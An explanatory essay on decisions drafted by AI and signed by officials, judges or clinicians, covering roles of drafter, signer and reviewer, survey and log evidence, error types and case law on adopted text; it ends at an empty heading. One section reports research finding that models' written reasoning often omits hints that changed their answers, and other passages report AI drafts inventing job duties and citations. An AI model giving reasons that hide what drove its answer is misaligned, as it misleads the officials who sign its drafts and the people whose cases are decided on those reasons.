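# Decisions drafted by AI and signed by people: who counts as author and who as reviewer

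## How people and AI systems now share the writing of decisions

An AI-drafted decision is one that a person or office issues under its own name after an AI system has written all or part of the text. Court orders, benefit refusals, grant terminations and clinicians' replies to patients can all be written this way. Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning they change someone's rights, money, liberty, health care or opportunities. The systems that draft them are mostly large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and produce new text on instruction.

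Officials have long signed texts that somebody else wrote, such as an opinion a law clerk drafts for a judge or a letter a caseworker drafts for the head of the office. AI workers are newer. An AI worker is an AI system that an organisation gives a recurring task a member of staff would otherwise do. When an AI worker writes part of a decision, it is less clear who is the author and who only reviewed the text. Four terms help to distinguish the roles. The drafter is the person or system that produces the first full text. The signer is the person in whose name the decision is issued. The author of record is the person or body to whom the official record attributes the decision and its reasons. The reviewer of record is the person the record names as having checked the draft before the decision was issued.

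### Outcome, reasons and document

A decision consists of an outcome, the reasons for it, and a document. The outcome is what happens to the person, such as the agency paying or refusing a benefit. The reasons are the findings of fact and the argument from those findings and the rules to the outcome. The document is the text the person receives, which records both the outcome and the reasons.

US rules on disability benefits keep these parts fairly distinct. J. J. Keller's *The decision of an administrative law judge* (2026) reproduces the federal regulation on these decisions. The regulation requires the judge, the official who hears a claimant's case inside the agency, to issue a written decision with findings of fact and reasons, and to mail a copy to the parties. It also lets the judge enter a fully favourable decision orally at the hearing, so an outcome can exist before anyone has written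 the document. The Social Security Administration's *Hearings, Appeals and Litigation Law manual (HALLEX)* has one section on instructions for writing a decision and another on writing it. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses separate documents. According to its *Explaining application refusals*, people whose visa or permit applications fail receive a refusal letter with an officer's decision note that explains why.

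Each part can be wrong even when the others are right. An official can rightly refuse a claim but give a bad reason, or reason well but send a letter that garbles the reasoning. A different person or system can also produce each part, so the common assurance that a human makes the decision may not cover the reasons or the wording. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses machine learning to fill in parts of a memo on a veteran's exposure to toxic chemicals, a job that takes 30 to 60 minutes by hand. A spokesman quoted in Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) said that the tool "does not make any decisions about the claims". That statement covers the outcome, but software may still have supplied the exposure history that the reasons may depend on.

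### What an AI worker can do at each stage

A decision requires someone to assemble the file, summarise it, choose the outcome, write the reasons, and then check, sign and issue the text. Software can help at every stage, but organisations allow it at some stages far more readily than at others.

Public bodies most readily admit to using AI to assemble and summarise material. Besides the memo tool, Nextgov describes a VA system that retrieves the evidence for a claim. Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board lets members and staff use AI to locate documents, create summaries, do research and make text more readable. The country's refugee tribunal is exploring tools that would draft summaries and prepare case files, according to Western Standard's *Canada's immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*. An official who reads only a summary bases the decision on whatever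 it contains, so summarising is more than clerical work. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge who had heard that a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

At the next stage, an AI worker can score the case, recommend a result or decide it outright. Organisations set their strictest limits here, and may set them on refusals in particular. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a 2025 briefing note for parliamentary questions, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse one. Some can approve applications. The note adds that officers are trained not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a hint to refuse.

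Language models seem well suited to writing the reasons for a decision. Given a file and a chosen outcome, a model can produce findings and an argument in minutes. It can usually do the same for the opposite outcome from the same file, so fluent reasons are weak evidence that they led to the decision.

People and AI systems can each check drafts the other wrote. The US Social Security Administration, for example, built a system that its adjudicators use to check human-written draft disability decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem.

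Someone then signs the decision. Even without AI, the signer need not be the person who made it. When a disability judge is unavailable, the Social Security Administration allows the chief judge of the hearing office to sign fully favourable decisions and dismissals on that judge's behalf, with written authorisation. The last step, issuing the decision, is the most mechanical. Software can post a letter to an online account or print and mail it without anyone looking at it again.

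### One refusal under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. Her file contains a scan, a letter in which her doctor says she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and a report in which the agency's medical examiner says she could do desk work. The agency refuses the benefit.

Suppose first that the official does everything. He reads the file, finds the examiner more convincing than the claimant's doctor, writes down why, and signs. He is the drafter, the signer and the author of record. There is no reviewer of record unless the agency requires a supervisor to countersign. If the claimant later asks why her doctor's letter did not count, the official can explain his own reasoning.

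In another case, the official decides and an AI worker writes the reasons. The official reads the same file, again prefers the examiner, and instructs the system to draft a refusal. The draft rejects the doctor's letter because the letter conflicts with the scan. The official had not thought about the scan, but the point looks sound and he signs. He chose the outcome, but the stated reason came from the AI, and he only read it and did not object. The record nonetheless attributes both to him.

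In another office, the AI system also proposes the outcome. It reads the file, recommends refusal and writes the finished letter, which an official signs. He may have studied every page and reached the same view, or he may have spent one minute on the letter. Either way, he started from an answer he had not produced. Much of the dispute about authorship is over whether agreeing with an answer amounts to making the decision.

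In the final arrangement, the AI worker issues the refusal itself, and a person gets involved only if the claimant appeals. The letter carries the agency's name, or the printed name of a director who has never seen the file. The agency is the author of record, and nobody has reviewed the draft. An appeals officer may later read the whole file carefully, but that officer becomes the author of a new decision on appeal. If the claimant takes the refusal as final or misses the deadline, no person ever reads the file.

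| Arrangement | Drafter | Signer | Author of record | Reviewer of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official does everything | Official | Official | Official | None, unless a supervisor countersigns |
| Official decides, AI writes the reasons | AI worker | Official | Official | Official |
| AI proposes outcome and reasons, official signs | AI worker | Official | Official | Official |
| AI issues, a person sees only appeals | AI worker | None, or a director in name only | Agency | None before issue |

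The two middle rows have the same names in the same places, although the official chose the outcome in one and the machine chose it in the other. Neither a claimant holding the letter nor a court that saw only the letter and the signature could tell which had happened.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to a health scientist, Dr Adé, saying that her current job did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. IRCC described that experience as including wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work and, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports, had never described it in her application. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, citing the Toronto Star, reports that the department stated in a disclaimer in the refusal letter that an officer had verified all the generated content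 and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

If the disclaimer is accurate about the recommendation, AI only described the applicant's job, and a person chose the outcome. But the outcome rested on that description, so a detail invented in the summary decided the case even though no machine recommended anything. The letter shows that there was a reviewer of record, but it cannot show that the review took place. Adé's lawyer asked how any human could have read the description and believed that it matched his client. IRCC's 2025 note had said that the department does not allow generative AI in support of decisions on applications. After the refusal became public, the department gave Jagannathan a similar answer, reported in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use such tools when deciding. Both statements are consistent with Adé's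 letter only if describing an applicant's work history is not part of deciding her case.

### How common shared drafting is

The best evidence on courts comes from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University, working with a sitting federal judge. From a list of 1,738 active US federal judges, they drew a random sample of 502, in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 responses (22.3%). A third of the bankruptcy judges in the sample answered (31 of 92), but only six of the 51 appeals judges did.

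Of the 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 5.4% used them daily and 17% weekly, while 19.6% used them monthly and another 19.6% rarely. The most widely tried tool was the AI research function in the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

Use for drafting was much rarer. The researchers asked what the judges used AI for, and 110 answered:

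| Task | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% |

The last line seems to contradict the 61.6%, since only 38.4% of judges had never used any of the tools, yet half said they do not use AI. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool but also ticked the box for no AI use. Seven of them used a tool rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight, or use so infrequent that the judges discounted it. The wording may also have contributed. The tools question named products, while the tasks question referred to "AI", which was deliberately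 left undefined. A judge who runs a search in Westlaw may think of it as using Westlaw. The 61.6% is therefore better read as the share of judges who have used a product that includes AI than as the share who see themselves as AI users.

With 112 responses from a population of 1,738, the researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way for a result near 50%. The drafting figure rests on two judges out of 110, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.2% to about 6%. These margins account only for random sampling error, not for the 390 judges who received the questionnaire and did not answer. If none of those judges had ever used a listed tool, the share of sampled judges who had used one would be 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the responses don't show where the true share lies between them. Linna, quoted in Northwestern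 Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, calls the random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, subject to the limitations of any survey. The team's method of selecting judges deserves that praise, but the description is too generous given how many did not reply.

The figures are also self-reported, which probably affects the one for drafting most. The judges answered in a year when colleagues had withdrawn orders over AI errors, and one respondent wrote that publishing invented citations would make him or her seriously consider resigning. Confidentiality helps, but a judge in that climate has little reason to volunteer that AI drafts the orders. Judges also may not know how much AI their staff use. Law clerks write much of what judges sign, and respondents thought that others in their chambers used AI more than they did, with 39.8% reporting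 that others used it for legal research. Several said they did not know what their staff used. Only 20.4% formally prohibited AI in chambers, and 24.1% had no official policy. The 1.8% therefore covers only judges who say they personally draft filed documents with AI, and the share of federal orders that began as AI text could be much higher.

Researchers in medicine have software logs, which don't depend on people reporting their own behaviour candidly. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied a large New York health system's audit logs, which automatically record what each user clicks. The logs covered 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024 and, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, more than 55,000 patient messages.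 A language model drafted a reply to every message, and the clinician could start from the draft or from a blank page. Clinicians chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where the system showed one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the model's instructions.

The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave clinicians more text to look past. Clinicians who started from a draft were slightly faster, with a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those who did not. Clicks on the draft button do not show how much of the machine's wording stayed in the message, or whether a clinician who began with a blank page had first read the draft and taken something from it.

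A Stanford pilot with 162 clinicians found a mean rate of 20%, similar to the New York figure, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, looked at 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that real-world pilots had low uptake and that clinicians nearly always edited the drafts before sending. All of this work predates the current generation of models, however, and better instructions alone had already changed uptake, so the 20% rate is sound for 2024 but doubtful for today.

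Most consequential decisions are made outside courts and clinics. US government agencies decide more cases a year than all the federal courts combined, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, but the figures on AI use are least direct for agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the federal inventory published in April 2026 lists 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a similar total but counts 41 agencies, and it puts growth at 69% because it starts from a higher figure for 2024. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. Use of generative AI, the kind that drafts, was rising quickly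 before the latest inventory. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 32 such uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

A use case is a system or a project, though, so one entry may be a trial with a handful of staff or a tool used on every claim an agency handles. Brookings reports that 17 of the Social Security Administration's entries (52%) support service delivery and benefits processing, a category that could include drafting refusals or answering the telephone. Agencies also compile the inventory themselves, and some offices are unsure what belongs in it.

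The inventory labels 445 uses in 2025 as "high-impact", but AI-drafted refusals may not be among them because of how the term is defined. For the 2024 inventory, the Biden administration required agencies to give details of rights- or safety-impacting systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. For 2025, the Trump administration changed the requirement to cover systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their flag between the two years, and in more than half of those cases the agency explained that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. A system that writes the reasons after an official has chosen the outcome falls outside the new wording. If the system also proposes the outcome, the agency can still say that the principal basis was the signing official's judgment.

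## How an AI-drafted decision differs from one drafted by a person

If an agency says a refusal is based mainly on its official's judgment, and treats the AI's text as a write-up of that judgment, it assumes that deciding and writing are separate tasks. They often overlap when one person does both.

### Writing as a test of the decision

Judges sometimes settle on an outcome, start drafting the opinion and find that it "won't write". Chad Oldfather (2008), a law professor, discusses this experience in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*. A person can reach a conclusion without having worked out every step. The writer has to state each step in the opinion, and so may notice that one is missing and change the outcome.

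In the hypothetical benefit case, the official prefers the agency's examiner to the claimant's doctor. To write the refusal himself, he has to explain why the doctor's twenty-minute limit on sitting does not matter. Suppose he goes back to the examiner's report and finds that the examiner never asked the claimant how long she could sit. He can no longer write the refusal honestly, so he grants the benefit or orders another examination. If he instead tells an AI worker to draft the refusal, the draft will contain a plausible sentence where that explanation belongs, such as the one about the scan, and he may never go back to the report.

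The New York courts' advisory committee on AI allows a judge to delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). That separation works if the judgment is complete before the drafting starts. But if judges sometimes discover through writing that their judgment was wrong, a judge who delegates the draft also delegates some of the judgment. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of judging in which a language model contributes to the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control". The judge then has to exercise that control by some means other than writing the reasons.

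The evidence that writing out a decision can change its outcome comes largely from judges' own accounts, which are a poor guide to how often this happens. Writing is also an imperfect test of an argument, because a determined writer can cover a gap with a vague phrase. Judges whose law clerks draft for them gave up part of this test long before language models, but a clerk who cannot make the argument work can tell the judge, whereas a model will usually just produce the argument. An organisation can restore some of the test by having the official write down the main reason before seeing any draft. It can also have the system draft the opposite outcome and ask the official to explain in their own words why that draft is wrong. Each uses up some of the time that the AI draft saves.

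### Whether the stated reasons produced the outcome

An official who chooses the outcome and has an AI write the reasons may sign an argument that played no part in the choice. Having the AI choose the outcome too does not solve this, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A benefit file contains many possible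 hints, such as a supervisor's note or an earlier refusal.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raised the same problem about legal arguments in an April 2026 lecture. The law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him as saying of models' arguments that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

People also write reasons after they have decided. In the same lecture, Posner spoke of a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them, and his experiments with Shivam Saran suggest how wide that gap can be. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a test that 31 US federal judges had taken earlier, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agrees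 with precedent. Comparing outcomes across the versions shows whether each factor affected the decisions, regardless of the reasons given.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken the same test decided like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. Few judges would write in an opinion that they felt sorry for the defendant, so a human opinion in such a case would probably also leave out something that influenced the result.

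Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with human judges on a problem about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, whereas the AI applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a firm rule than when it was a flexible standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. "No mistakes" here means agreement with the answer the legal rules dictate. By that measure, stretching a standard to reach a fairer result counts as an error, though lawyers disagree about whether it should.

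Newer models seem to share GPT-4o's tendency to apply rules strictly. The benchmark *JusticeAxis* (2026) separately measures how often models apply rules too rigidly and how often they exercise discretion without grounds. GPT-5.6 was too rigid in 5.5% of cases and ungrounded in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 was too rigid in 11.7% and ungrounded in 3.9%. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, was more often ungrounded (30.5%) than too rigid (14.8%). If a judge is swayed by sympathy and then has a strong model write the opinion, the model is therefore likely to return an argument from precedent, which may be good but won't be the judge's own.

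### What the drafter has to work with

A model drafts from the file someone gives it and from what it learned in training. A caseworker can also phone the doctor, remember something from the hearing or notice that a page is missing. A model with access to other databases can retrieve more, but if nobody has written a fact down, someone has to ask for it.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, found a large difference in how often clinicians and models ask questions. The team, at Dartmouth, collected about 146,000 patient messages sent through a hospital's online portal, along with clinicians' replies. They trained models on 144,000 of these exchanges and drew three test sets, of 300, 100 and 300 messages, from the rest. For each test message, a model received the patient's text and a summary of the medical record.

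Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. Three small models of the kind a hospital can run on its own computers included such questions in 2% of their drafts when given no special instructions. The models mostly answered from the information they had. Of their drafts, 89% contained a medical assessment, against 34% of the clinicians' replies, and 82% proposed a treatment or test, against 19%.

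The share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 26% when the prompt described the themes that clinicians usually cover, and to 29% with one form of extra training. The habit of answering without asking is therefore partly a default that can be changed. These figures come only from models with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and larger current models may ask more readily. Software labelled the themes with some error, but far too little to explain a gap between 2% and 36%.

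Designers sometimes decide in advance what a draft will contain when the case file lacks information. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, built a system to sit the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. If the exam case did not mention whether the appellant had met a formal requirement, the system assumed that it had. If the case indicated that a requirement was unmet, the system wrote in the draft judgment that the appellant had corrected the defect on time when asked, unless the case clearly ruled this out. This convention is sensible for an exam, but in a live dispute it would put an invented event into the findings of fact.

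### Errors in the text and errors missing from it

Such an invention is an error of commission, something false or wrong in the text. Williams gives fabricated citations and misquoted sources as examples, and the robot panels in Dr Adé's refusal letter were another. An error of omission is something missing that should be there, such as a decisive fact or a binding precedent. Williams cites a New York judge who regards AI-generated filings that ignore the controlling appeal court's decisions as a major problem.

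A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, but an omission may not be visible in the draft at all. Suppose two claimants' files are identical except that one contains a doctor's letter. If the model overlooks the letter, both claimants could receive the same refusal, word for word. The refusal would contain a serious error for the claimant with the letter and perhaps none for the other, and the reviewer could find that error only by opening the file, however carefully they read the draft.

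Williams goes further and argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. This slightly overstates the problem, because a reviewer with a list of the evidence and of every argument the claimant raised can check each item against the draft without writing a decision from scratch. But someone has to compile that list from the file, and if the same model does it, the list may omit the letter too.

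Human drafters also leave things out, but when a caseworker writes the draft, at least one person has normally read the file, and a supervisor can ask her about the letter. With an AI draft, it is possible that nobody has read the file.

Polished prose also makes readers less likely to suspect errors. Karp and colleagues saw this when they gave three models the Polish examination after the human candidates had finished. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, each answered 50 multiple-choice questions and wrote a judgment on one case that the team had not seen before. The models could search legislation and past rulings, which the human candidates could not. The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark them.

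| Model | Multiple-choice score | Committee: substance (of 90) | Committee: language (of 10) | Committee total | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 30 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 23 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 70% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% reflects limits on how fast the team could send it requests. It finished only 30 of the questions in the hour and got 20 right.

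All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude cited provisions that do not exist, and reached a largely correct outcome through reasoning that the committee found contradictory. Bielik left key allegations unanswered. Yet GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional enough that the committee at first had the impression it was legally sound. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and similar details with about 98% accuracy, so its main weakness was in applying the law to the facts.

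Karp and colleagues use a small sample, one judgment per model on one case, and compare the models with the pass mark rather than with the candidates who sat the same paper. They also contradict themselves about the marking, reporting that the committee faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several panel members where the case needed one, and Claude for naming one where it needed three. The best model fell 13 marks short of a pass, however, so this inconsistency is unlikely to have changed the result.

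Raters in India were much more generous. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, asked 50 advanced law students to score work by five chatbots of early 2024 (ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2) and by one lawyer with a year's experience. All six had the same case, about a customer who found insects in a drink, and the students did not know that a person had produced one of the sets. On the drafted judgment the chatbots generally scored higher than the lawyer, with Claude 3 on top. Some 52% of the raters took Claude's judgment for human work and only 24% took the lawyer's for it. (Hemrajani's percentages and head counts, taken together, imply that about 33 students answered that question.)

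In a separate task, the chatbots had to find relevant precedents, and every case they cited was either invented or inapplicable. Yet some students had praised Claude's judgment for recalling case law accurately, which suggests that they were partly rating how accurate the text looked. The Polish examiners had a similar first impression before they read further. The two studies therefore conflict less than their scores do. A single junior lawyer is also a weak stand-in for human drafters in general.

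Newer models have probably surpassed the scores in both. On *JusticeAxis*, GPT-5.6 was correct 91% of the time on average across four parts of a judgment, Gemini 3.8 Flash 84% and Claude Sonnet 5 79%. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a blind test at Stanford in which sixteen US law professors rated AI answers to questions on contract law above their colleagues' answers. But the answers were short and written for students, and a professor's preference doesn't prove that every authority in a long judgment is real and relevant. Model size also still matters. Two open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters averaged only 49% and 32% on *JusticeAxis*, and an office that has to keep its files on its own machines may well be using a model of about that size.

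### One error in thousands of cases

If one model drafts decisions for many officials, a mistake in how it interprets a rule can appear in every case the rule covers, whereas officials who draft their own decisions make different mistakes.

Suppose an agency has 100 officials who each decide 100 cases a year. Each official has an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain rule, and anyone who misreads it gets all 100 cases wrong. On average, one official misreads the rule, so 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If a single model drafts every decision and also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 100 wrong decisions. But with the officials, there is a 63% chance that at least one misreads the rule and almost no chance that more than five do. With the model, there is a 99% chance of no error and a 1% chance that all 10,000 decisions are wrong.

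Real officials are less independent than this. They learn from the same manual and copy the same template letters, so an agency could make uniform errors well before it had AI. But officials who read a rule differently have different refusal rates, and a manager can see when one stands out. If the whole office uses the same model, the manager may have no other drafter to compare it with. Repetition helps once someone has found the mistake, because the agency can search for every decision with the same faulty paragraph and reopen them together.

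The uniformity is also attractive, because most people would want two defendants with the same facts to get the same sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied far less than the judges'. But a consistent sentence can still be wrong, and the answer a model consistently gives may depend heavily on the model. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave different models identical scenarios about whether to break a contract when breaking it would be more profitable than keeping it. One model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling a model to act as an attorney moved the advice toward breach in some model families and away from it in others. Whoever chooses an office's software could therefore change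 thousands of outcomes without reading any of the files.

### A record but no witness

AI drafting can leave a far better process record than a person drafting alone does. A process record consists of the stored prompts, model version, source files, drafts and edits from which someone can later reconstruct how a decision was made. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses a similar record from Stanford's health system, containing the prompt, the patient's text, the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply for 146,681 messages. The researchers could therefore compare each draft with the reply that was sent and classify the drafting errors. An official who drafts alone seldom leaves a comparable record, because most of the early versions were never written down.

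The original draft is worth keeping even when the use of AI is light. Posner and Saran (2025) opened *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post about their first experiment, with a note that Claude had written it from their paper and that they had lightly edited it. The post calls the tested model GPT-4, but the paper's abstract calls it GPT-4o. The slip is trivial, but a reader would need the original draft to tell whether it came from Claude or from the editing.

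With a full record, an investigator can also rerun the case. She can have the same model draft the decision several times with the doctor's letter in the file and several times without it, because a model's output can vary from run to run. If refusals are just as frequent with the letter as without it, the letter probably made no difference to the outcome, even if the draft discusses it at length. This applies the method of the war crimes experiment to a single file. An official can't be tested this way, because he will remember the case. Rerunning the case requires the exact model version, which the Stanford researchers don't list among the fields they kept for their analysis.

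A model can't give evidence about how it drafted a decision, because it doesn't remember doing so. If someone asks it a year later why the draft discounted a letter, it will generate a new explanation from whatever text it is then given. A person's memory is unreliable too, but a lawyer can question him under oath, compare his answer with what colleagues remember and hold him to it. Courts often protect judges and officials from such questions, so the loss in formal proceedings may be modest. It is probably greater inside organisations, where a supervisor puzzled by a draft would normally just ask the person who wrote it.

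### Cheap drafts and costly checks

A model can write a page in seconds, and the next thousand pages cost little more. A person still takes as long as ever to read them, and checking for omissions takes longer because the reader has to go back to the file. Courts face the same imbalance in the filings they receive. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but hardly enough to explain that rise.

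A draft ought to save the person who signs it some writing. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much by comparing models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. They counted the content that matched (M), the content that the clinician would have to add (A) and the content that the clinician would have to delete (D), and scored each draft as

2M / (2M + A + D).

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 with a prompt that described the usual themes, and the best small model scored 0.25 after special training. Seegmiller and colleagues present these scores as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24. The best models therefore matched a colleague, and a good part of the shortfall comes from clinicians answering the same message differently.

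The 26% saving is relative to a clinician who deletes the entire draft (M + D) and then writes the entire reply (M + A). A clinician starting from a blank page has only M + A to write. Gemini's drafts contained about 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only about 20% of the draft text was usable. For a reply with 100 units of content, a clinician would therefore add roughly 57 units and delete 172, making 229 edits, compared with 100 from a blank page. The draft may still save time, because deleting a sentence is much quicker than composing one. The New York audit logs show a slight gain in speed, which is consistent with a small saving.

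*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from two hospital-run models with drafts from Epic, the company whose software many US hospitals use for patient records. Clinicians rated the hospital models' drafts higher on 51 selected messages and thought they would need less editing. These drafts were better mainly in completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness, and clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical advice. Better drafts may therefore take less time to edit, but clinicians still need to check each one.

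Another model could check a decision as quickly as the first one drafted it, but its marking may be unreliable. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis when it marked the three judgments. It gave each of them 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions, while the committee gave each of them zero. Its overall scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee. GPT-4o was no longer new at the time, and a current model would very likely mark more strictly. The Chamber would still need a panel of experts to read the judgments closely to find out whether the model was strict about the right things.

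## The view that whoever signs is the author

The simplest view of authorship is that whoever signs a decision is its author. On this view, an official who signs an AI worker's draft adopts the whole text, including any errors, whether he rewrote every line or changed nothing.

### Signing as adoption

The law already treats signatures this way in other settings. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print on an order form for a cigarette machine because she had signed it, even though she had not read it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every filing, and a lawyer who signs certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. The US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the penalty for a filing that broke this rule fell on the individual who signed it, not on the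 law firm. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible with the signer in most cases.

A New York judge applied the rule to AI-generated text in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). One lawyer had used ChatGPT for his research, and it produced invented cases. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing, without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge penalised both lawyers and their firm, although the colleague had written none of the false text.

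Once a judge signs an opinion that a law clerk drafted, it binds the parties as the judge's own, and the losing side generally cannot appeal on the ground that a clerk wrote it. Supporters of the signature view see no reason to treat an AI draft differently. The person who receives a decision can rarely find out who wrote which sentence, and should not have to. If authorship depended on how an office divided its work, the losing party could reopen almost any decision by asking who drafted it, and officials could escape blame by leaving more of the drafting to software. A signer who will answer for every mistake also has a reason to read the draft, and to refuse to sign if there is no time to check it.

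### Judgments copied from one side's submissions

Courts have tested this view in cases where judges signed findings written by the winning party's lawyers, who are much less neutral than a clerk. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* (1964), the US Supreme Court disapproved of the practice but said such findings were still "formally" the judge's and would stand if the evidence supported them.

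The leading US case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme and claimed that the city rejected her because she was a woman. After the trial, the judge sent the parties a short memorandum explaining why she had won, and asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The city objected to the draft in detail. The judge then issued findings that followed the draft in places but differed considerably in organisation and content. An appeals court examined them with extra suspicion because they drew on her lawyer's draft, and reversed. The Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory. It held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that the ordinary test applies to them, so an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous.

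*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013) involved far more copying. A trial judge had awarded damages to a child who suffered brain damage at birth. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost entirely from the family's submissions. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge has done the job properly, and a challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues. The Supreme Court then reviewed the findings on their merits and upheld only one doctor's liability, for failing to obtain informed consent.

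Both courts accepted that a judge can adopt another person's text, and *Cojocaru* shows that adopted text remains open to correction like any other. But neither court treated the signature as conclusive. In *Anderson* the Supreme Court relied on the judge's memorandum, the city's chance to object and the differences between the draft and the final findings. In *Cojocaru* the signature raised a presumption that evidence could rebut. Both judges had also sat through a trial before they copied anything, so they did not depend on the draft for their knowledge of the case, as an official who signs an AI-drafted refusal may.

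### An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft

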